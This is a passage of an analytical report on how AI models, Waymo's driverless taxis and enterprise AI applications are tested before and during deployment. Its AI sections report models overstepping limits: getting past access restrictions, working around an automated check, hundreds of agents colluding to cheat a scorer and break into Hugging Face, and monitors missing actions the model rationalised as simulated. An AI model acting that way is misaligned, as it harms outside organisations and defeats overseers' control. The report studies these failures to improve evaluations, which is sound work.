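They then showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. A different judge might still tell the sessions apart, because the researchers had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and both were based on GPT-5.4. They also used only sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code, and these may have been easier to simulate than others.

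OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents, as in the simulated coding tasks in Astra's system card. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never tried to get around the automatic reviewer that checks its actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 5% of the time.

All these rates depend on the graders, which make mistakes. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one poor score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Comparing predictions with observed rates doesn't expose such mistakes, because the same grader judges both. If it wrongly counts translations as violations before and after the release, the prediction will look accurate. Some graders also read the model's written reasoning, for instance to tell an invented fact from an honest error. These graders, like the monitors for Astra, therefore need checking again with each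 new model.

Replay might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The conversations would have been realistic, but someone would also have had to tell the grader to look for sycophancy, which is not one of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers tracked. The nearest are reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional reliance, and for GPT-5.4 the method predicted only a third of the observed rate of encouraging emotional reliance. The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour might have found the flattery without anyone asking for it, but so far it has found only one fault, calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about.

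## A long-running OpenAI model in 2026: failures found in limited use

A replay that stops after one answer can't show what a model does when it works alone for hours. In 2026 OpenAI had an internal model built for such work, and the model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the model behaved during limited, monitored internal use. The model did things that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access.

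### What the evaluations missed

The model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public submission. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on.

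OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. The failure in OpenAI's test had therefore affected the result of Prime Intellect's evaluation.

In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. An automated check stopped the first attempt, and the model worked around the check. It explained its purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

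OpenAI concludes that a series of steps can lead to something nobody would have approved, even when each step looks acceptable. Many safeguards for AI assistants judge one action at a time. Suppose a bank lets its assistant pay refunds of up to £100 without approval. If the assistant settles a £400 claim with four refunds of £100, each payment passes an individual check. A test that scores each action separately has the same weakness.

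Short tests can also miss failures that occur in long sessions. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and a ten-minute test can't detect an instruction that gets lost in the third hour. Long sessions also contain more opportunities for failure. If a model has an independent 1% chance of doing something forbidden at each obstacle, the fault will show up in about 5% of runs with five obstacles and 87% of runs with 200.

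The contest case arose in an internal evaluation rather than in real use, so a long, open-ended test can expose such behaviour before staff rely on the model.

### The repairs and the evidence for them

OpenAI changed both the model and the system around it. It wrote new evaluations based on the observed failures and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session. If the monitor detects signs that the model may be getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm.

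To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rates the ones they missed as low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI replays ordinary ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves in typical use. This replay instead started from situations that had already gone wrong, so it can show whether the safeguards handle known kinds of failure, but it can't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. False alarms matter because users who see many of them may get into the habit of dismissing them.

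OpenAI doesn't publish the number of situations or the share of misaligned actions caught. It cautions that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction of its environment is imperfect. A replay without an alarm may therefore mean that the model did nothing wrong the second time. To judge the monitor, readers would need to know how many misaligned actions occurred in the replays.

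The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. Raters would call this minor if they judged the outcome, but might not if they judged what the command would have done.

OpenAI says that better results on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. If proven, this link would justify using the evaluations to judge later versions. But OpenAI gives no rates before or after. It also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. And "production" here meant limited use by OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ a good deal from customers'.

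The clean record since then is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how much the model was used. If staff had run 1,000 independent sessions and the monitor would have caught any serious failure, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often, and each adjustment changes the configuration that the replay tested.

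### Tests that reached real organisations

On the day OpenAI published this account, it concluded that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The safeguards on internal use had not covered these agents. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

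Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each of them. About 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

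The agents shared their findings and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Each agent was in this sense a component, and testing one would not have predicted what hundreds did when they could communicate.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had noticed at the time. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious, and published its assessment in September.

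In all four incidents, the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In the most worrying case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first considered the July incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

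### Why realism and isolation conflict

For these tests, both companies deliberately switched off safeguards that their public services use, to measure what the models could do, as UK AISI did with Astra. Such a test can be more dangerous than the public service, and its containment has to prevent the harm that filters prevent in production.

OpenAI's agents also lacked the system prompts and the automatic reviewer that its products use. After the incident, the company wrote an evaluation of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the simpler prompts used in research. (The technical report names ChatGPT's harness in one place and that of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another.)

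If this figure holds, we can learn very little from the tested configuration about how often the same model would do such things when customers use it. But OpenAI publishes no counts, and "can drop" doesn't specify how often the fall is that large. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that outside investigators would need to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations to investigate thoroughly. A rate for one agent also wouldn't show how many agents would attack if they could help one another.

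A realistic test needs some of the connections that make isolation difficult. For example, an agent that writes software must be able to install software packages. OpenAI supplied these through a shared internal service so that agents would not need the open internet. This service connected agents that should have been separate, and unknown faults in it gave some of them a way out.

The tasks pose a similar problem. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and METR notes that some were impossible by mistake. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the messaging when they were allowed to work for longer. Some agents had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's products offer.

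*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. This makes tests safer, but it excludes the impossible tasks that occur in ordinary work, where files go missing and customers ask for things that can't be done. Anthropic is therefore adding impossible tasks to its simulated alignment tests, where an agent that looks for another way to complete the task should harm nobody.

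Its other new rules for cybersecurity tests also favour isolation. Tests run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each test. The prompt has to state which systems are in scope, and it should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that there is none. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers must first determine whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds. This also addresses cases like the UK AISI incident with Mythos 5, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

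### What a simulation loses

Unlike OpenAI's account of its long-running model, Anthropic's September assessment gives failure rates for evaluations based on incidents. Anthropic built three kinds of simulated scenario. The first was a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The second set coding tasks that the model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its environment. The third was a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident. The table shows how often four of the eight production models failed.

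| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5 in the first two scenarios. But the ranking depends on the scenario, since Sonnet 4.6 did fairly well in one and worst in the other. Anthropic warns against reading the ranking too precisely.

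The percentages don't show how often such failures would happen in live use, because an automated tester tried to provoke them and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers' work creates the same conditions. The zeros in the last column may mean that Claude models would not have joined the attack, or that the simplified copy lacks something that led OpenAI's agents to join. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, so the copy can at least produce the behaviour.

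In every run of the hacking exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly stated that its situation was fake in some way. Anthropic has to make the simulated world convincing, but a language model plays the people in it, and their messages may read as machine-written. Recognising the simulation may have changed the model's behaviour, as it may have in UK AISI's Astra test, so the rate of such actions on real systems could be different.

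Anthropic could investigate this further because it had the transcripts of the real incidents. It restarted Mythos 5 partway through them, with the evidence edited. Signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements that everything was simulated are therefore a poor guide to how it would have acted otherwise.

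The same method produced a different result for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model took some action against the company in about 69% of the runs restarted from the original situation. When the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate was 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A test of this model therefore has to be accurate about what it is permitted to do, while extra signs that the company is real make little difference.

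Anthropic's tests of newer models on restarted transcripts were limited because the models started from another model's actions and usually took only one turn. Opus 5 almost always declined to continue from the chosen point in the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never declined in the incident involving an internal research model, so good behaviour in one replayed incident may not carry over to another.

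Anthropic also used the transcripts to test its monitors. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI's whole-session monitor could have the same problem, since more context also includes more of the model's own justifications.

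A fixed transcript can't show how the model would react to being stopped. In limited further tests, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again after an automatic block. OpenAI's replays let the model choose its actions again, which means they could in principle show such reactions but also means they don't repeat the original events exactly.

Simulated services also leave out unexpected faults. The Hugging Face attack relied on flaws in real software that its makers didn't know about, so nobody could have copied them into a simulation beforehand. Anthropic kept the weaknesses in its version simple because it wanted to measure whether a model would attack, not whether it could. To learn whether a test enclosure can contain a model, testers have to attack the real enclosure. Anthropic now asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside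 a second enclosure.

Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and programs, and the company suspects that this inclines its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model trained this way may carry the assumption into live use.

### Limited use as the next stage

Since sealed tests omit so much, some evidence has to come from real use. OpenAI expands that use in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in closed environments during research, monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment when customers get access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published a month earlier, calls the closed environment an "offline world" and acknowledges that research settings differ from customers' settings.

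Under this approach, a sealed test only has to give enough confidence for a small group to use the model under supervision, not prove that the model is safe for everyone. The group's use then provides evidence for or against the next step. The long-running model is a fair example, because OpenAI found the problems while few people had access. But limited use can still cause harm. The contest entry was public within an hour or so, and other entrants who had read it still knew what it said after it was closed.

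Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models and that stricter isolation has delayed research.

The evidence helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents using the shared service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

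## Waymo: from simulation and part tests to a working taxi service

Driverless taxis also reached the public in stages, over many more years than AI agents did. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first has people drive its cars in a new area. Then its automated system drives with a trained operator on board, and the operator leaves only once Waymo considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to Waymo's online safety data, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Before each stage, the company had to decide how much to trust tests that differed from the service it was about to start.

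### How one kind of test supports the next

*Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) outlines Waymo's safety case, which argues that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. That standard allows for some crashes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the guidelines for approving a release, a decision Waymo bases on twelve criteria.

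*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) is older but gives the fullest description of the tests. It explains that Waymo derives the requirements for a part from the driving it will have to support. For example, a car going 25 miles an hour that takes one second to react and then brakes firmly (at 5 metres per second squared) stops within about 24 metres. At 65 miles an hour it needs about 114 metres. A forward sensor with a range of 60 metres would therefore be adequate on a residential street but dangerous on a fast road. The bench test of the sensor is the same in both cases, but its result applies only to roads with the speeds the requirement assumed.

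The table compares the main kinds of evidence on the four points.

| Evidence | Thing tested | Configuration | Conditions of use | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of parts | A sensor, brake, computer or piece of software | That part's own settings | Chosen by the tester, including forced faults | Whether the part meets its requirement |
| Simulation | Driving software in a modelled car, among modelled road users | The version under evaluation | Recorded or invented situations, including rare ones | Predicted collisions, unfinished trips and broken traffic rules |
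| Closed course | A real car | The candidate version | Staged situations | Behaviour in those situations |
| Public roads with an operator | A real car and a person who can take over | The version under evaluation | Real traffic | Real collisions, and simulated ones after takeovers |
| First driverless trips | The whole service, including remote staff | The approved version | Real traffic and passengers, but few cars | Performance against the approval criteria |

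Simulation does much of the work because it can cover thousands of dangerous situations that a test car would rarely meet. Suppose a Waymo car once braked for a cyclist, and the van behind it stopped in time. Engineers can run a new software version on the recording. If the new version brakes later and harder, the recorded van is no longer a reliable guide, so the simulator has to calculate what its driver would have done. (OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations avoids this problem by stopping after one answer.)

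The simulated result then depends on how the car brakes and how the van driver reacts. Waymo can check the braking by having a real car brake equally hard on a closed course and comparing the result with the simulation. It can't check the van driver's reaction as directly, and models human reactions using recordings of ordinary driving and research on reaction times. Webb and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about these models, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

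Driving with an operator reduces this dependence on the simulator. The car drives in real traffic, and Waymo simulates only what would have happened after the operator took control. Without this simulation, every collision the operator prevented would count as a success for the software. However, gathering evidence this way takes longer. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed 6.1 million miles of such driving. They considered this enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but serious collisions are much rarer, so detecting differences in their rate takes more miles.

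When Webb and colleagues wrote, Waymo's automated system had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 without a driver. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers in Phoenix would have about 0.14 injury crashes in 74,000 miles. Driving that far without an injury crash was therefore almost no evidence about injury risk, and Waymo had to base its decision to continue on simulation and supervised driving.

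*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, an outside review from 2025, says safety is supposed to start as a property that emerges during development, become a prediction that must be acceptable before release, and end as confidence that grows with use. Waymo's good record on the road supports the process as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the simulator, because the other tests might have compensated for the simulator's errors. To judge the simulator, outsiders would need to compare the crash rates it predicted for a release with the rates that followed. OpenAI's researchers published a comparison of this kind for replay. The 2020 paper has no such comparison, and Waymo keeps the scenarios and measures of its collision-avoidance tests confidential.

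### Crashes compared with human drivers

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving across eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, the same group found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark.

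To make the comparison fair, the researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers also raise the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of those crashes go unreported.

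The human benchmarks also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count how many of its own cars crash, so the human figures have to count cars too. In the United States, the rate from police reports is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo with the first figure would set the human benchmark far too low.

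Waymo applies the same method to its newest data. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The 95% intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, which ignores any uncertainty in the benchmark.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
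| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance. The difference is too large to be chance, though the exact percentage is uncertain because it is based on three events.

The reduction varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and even a car that drives very carefully can't always avoid being hit from behind. Schwall and colleagues had found only one collision, in simulation, in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle in front.

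The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The 32% correction is the easiest possible source of error to test. Without it, the human rate for injury crashes falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

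A more basic objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on road safety as it is, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data help with the problem of old cars, but not with that of drunk drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers of the latest cars.

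Professional drivers are another natural comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says there are no public data for them across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared automated cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. For Waymo's driverless cars, the study had only about a million miles of data.

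Even after the adjustment for location, the comparison doesn't account for crashes being more frequent late at night. Waymo can't correct for the hour because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). This limits where the result applies but doesn't make the comparison on those roads unfair.

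Independence is harder to settle. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator has the mileage records needed to calculate a rate and also has an interest in the result. They consider transparent methods and independent replication a better answer than excluding the operator. Waymo publishes its data for download, and US rules require it to report the crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company still makes some choices itself, such as marking a crash's severity as unknown when it can't get the police report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

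*Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly checks the results of Kusano and colleagues without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from all companies with the mix for human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found that intersection crashes fell more than other types, so they should make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, and in this comparison they do. But the mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers overall.

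### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of rides and disrupted traffic. Videos showed several of them in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

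Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, says that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. With lights out over a large area, many cars sent requests at about the same time, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily stopped the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

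Independent reporting confirms that cars stopped and blocked traffic. The explanation comes only from Waymo, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) attributes it to the company. It is plausible, and it doesn't seem invented, because it isn't very flattering to Waymo. But Waymo doesn't publish the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of cars that got stuck, so readers can't compare the 7,000 successful crossings with the delays and failures.

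Invented numbers show how such a backlog can arise. Suppose ten remote staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 300 cars each ask for help once every half hour, so about ten requests arrive every minute and the staff answer each one almost at once. If the traffic lights fail and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can keep only 200 cars moving. The other 100 are stopped at any moment, and each request takes about five minutes.

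A test of a single car would not reveal this, even during the power failure. The car would ask for confirmation, receive it within 30 seconds and drive on. A fleet of 100 cars with the same ten staff would also do well, because it would send only about ten requests a minute. This fits Waymo's statement that it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. As with Ariane 5, Waymo kept a feature with a good record while conditions changed. At Penda Health, too, replies slowed only when many clinicians used the tool at once.

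The failure also shows an error in the earlier safety argument. In 2020, Webb and colleagues wrote that the system needs no remote help for anything "safety-critical or latency-sensitive", meaning anything that can't wait. That may be true of a single car, which can stop safely until someone answers, but the traffic behind it, or an ambulance in that traffic, can't wait. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment noting that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately may not be able to prioritize them that way.

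Waymo could have looked for the problem before the power failure by multiplying the number of requests a single car sends at dark signals by the size of the fleet, then sending that many requests to its remote staff or to a simulation of them. Waymo does not say whether it had done this before December. The 2020 paper says that the company analyses its remote assistance for hazards and tests it, but a test of whether staff give the right answer would not show how long the thousandth car in the queue has to wait.

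Waymo's main fix is to give the cars more information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce requests to staff in the next power failure. It would help less in a flood or an earthquake, when other problems might cause the cars to request help from the same staff. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should now require some proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

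### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo had updated the software in November, but the district reported more violations after that.

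Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. Austin has one of Waymo's best records, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no serious ones in 21 million miles. A car meets a stopped school bus on only a tiny fraction of its miles, and when it passes one illegally, there is usually no child in its path. The crash rate can therefore stay low for a long time while the cars regularly break a rule that exists to prevent deaths.

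Tests of particular situations are better suited to finding such a rare fault. Webb and colleagues say that Waymo tests compliance with traffic rules, including those that rarely come up on the road. School-bus rules therefore fell within the method's scope, but the tests did not prevent the violations. If the district's later count is right, they also made the November repair look more effective than it was. Real stops differ in the bus's position, the number of lanes and what hides the flashing lights, and a set of simulated stops may omit the combinations that lead to violations.

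### A new city or a new software version

Webb and colleagues say that Waymo requires a new approval decision for a new software version, a major change of hardware, the removal of the operator or a significant extension of the operating area. California's rules are similar in that the Department of Motor Vehicles approves a specific operating area. A Waymo filing with the state's utilities commission includes a map of the area that the department approved on 21 November 2025.

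A crash reduction measured in one city may not hold in another. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco, but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Applying the San Francisco percentage to the human rate in Los Angeles would have given an estimate of about 0.25 injury crashes per million miles. The actual rate is 0.86, more than three times as high.

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Part of the spread in the benchmarks may come from differences in how often people report crashes, since Waymo uses one national correction for unreported crashes in every city. For a rough prediction about a similar city, the rate from Waymo's existing cities may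 be a better starting point than the percentage difference from human drivers.

Evidence for a single city builds up slowly. In September 2025, Waymo made no comparison for Atlanta because it had driven too few miles there. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) first included the city the following June. Waymo has now driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, enough to show that injury crashes are rarer than with human drivers, with 7 where the benchmark predicts about 56. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is strong evidence because the benchmark predicts about ten serious crashes there and Waymo had none.

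For serious crashes in Atlanta, Waymo therefore has to rely on results from its other cities. It argues that each good result increases confidence in its approval process, and that the process should produce similar results elsewhere. The large reductions in five cities support this argument, most strongly for places with similar roads and weather. Waymo notes that none of its current cities gets much snow.

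A new software version has no safety record when Waymo releases it. The published rates combine many versions, so they show that the company's updates have worked well on the whole, but they don't show that the latest one is safe. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At its average rates, that gives about 34 injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones. If a version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the increase would probably be visible within the quarter. If it doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number would rise only to about 1.1, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, and Waymo might replace the version before there was enough evidence. For the rarest and worst crashes, the argument for each release still depends on simulation and tests of particular situations, even after 271 million miles.

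## Singapore's assurance pilot: testing the output and the steps behind it

Few organisations that adopt a language model have anything like Waymo's mileage or simulators. A hospital or a bank may have to judge a new application after a few weeks of testing on a few hundred examples. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how such testing works in practice. They brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. About half the participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

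### Seventeen applications

The rules required an outside firm to test the application itself, not just the model inside it, and excluded applications that nobody planned to deploy. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of these were trial versions or open only to selected users. Most served an organisation's own staff. They included an anti-money-laundering assistant, a coding assistant and a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients.

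The testers drew on four kinds of test data, and many combined several.

| Kind of test data | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated situations, especially unusual ones | 10 | Invented travellers with different needs question Changi Airport's chatbot |
| Data specific to the application | 9 | Old medical reports from Changi General Hospital |
| Attacks, known as red-teaming | 7 | Attempts to make a manufacturer's chatbot disclose trade secrets |
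| Public benchmarks | 5 | Standard content-safety questions for a health assistant |

Testers used public benchmarks mainly for general risks such as offensive content. No public benchmark covers a company's internal documents, so testers needed other questions for those. Verify AI, which tested an insurer's chatbot on road safety, had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot consults. This is quick, but the questions may share the document's wording, which would make the right passage easier to find than when drivers ask in their own words.

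Finding or creating suitable test data was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases. Even where an organisation had years of records, experts often had to go through them and write down the correct answers. Privacy and confidentiality rules also restricted what testers could see.

In four cases, the testers lacked adequate tracing inside the application. A trace records what each part received and what it passed on. Without one, a tester who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the retriever found the wrong page or the model ignored the right one. The AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) reports that inadequate tracing made the chatbot's invented answers harder to explain. The foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), on the anti-money-laundering assistant, concludes that developers have to plan for tracing when they design the system.

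Some companies had traces but preferred not to share them. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, an account of testing the company's investment research assistant in the pilot, says the company did not open all the internal parts to testing because it wanted to protect its intellectual property and had little time. It acknowledges that testing them would have made faults easier to diagnose.

### Changi General Hospital's report summariser

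Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, let its tester examine more of its application's internal steps. The application reads doctors' reports on a colonoscopy and on the tissue they removed. A fine-tuned Claude model extracts the key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends when the patient should have her next examination. The recommendation should follow guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force.

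The hospital hoped to use the application widely without checking every summary by hand, so it needed an automatic test that agreed with expert judgement. It first compared the final output, including the facts and the recommendation, with an expert's version, using a ready-made score for the quality of summaries. The AI Verify Foundation points out that such a score may give every claim equal weight. A summary with nine correct details and the wrong number of polyps could then score well, even though the error might make it useless.

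The foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe first compared each of eight extracted facts with the expert's version, then checked the recommendation against the guideline. The guideline works as a decision tree, a series of questions about the facts that leads to one answer. SoftServe wrote this tree as a computer program that took the facts the application had extracted and returned the recommendation they implied.

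If this result differs from the expert's recommendation, the application's factual errors are serious enough to change the patient's care. If it differs from the application's own recommendation, the model did not correctly apply the guideline to the facts it reported. Neither comparison needs a second language model as a judge, because the program always gives the same answer for the same facts.

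SoftServe ran the tests on about 100 anonymised historical reports in a staging environment, separate from the live service. The work took around 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but the case study says the recommendation sometimes matched the expert's even though the application had got a fact wrong, probably because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. It also says the hospital might have fitted its prompt too closely to particular examples, which nobody had yet investigated.

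### An illustration of a hidden error

This illustration uses invented patients and a much simpler rule than the real guideline. Under this rule, a patient returns after three years if she had at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more. Otherwise, she returns after seven years.

| Patient | Doctor's report | Facts the application extracts | Interval those facts imply | Interval the application recommends | Correct interval |
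|---|---|---|---|---|---|
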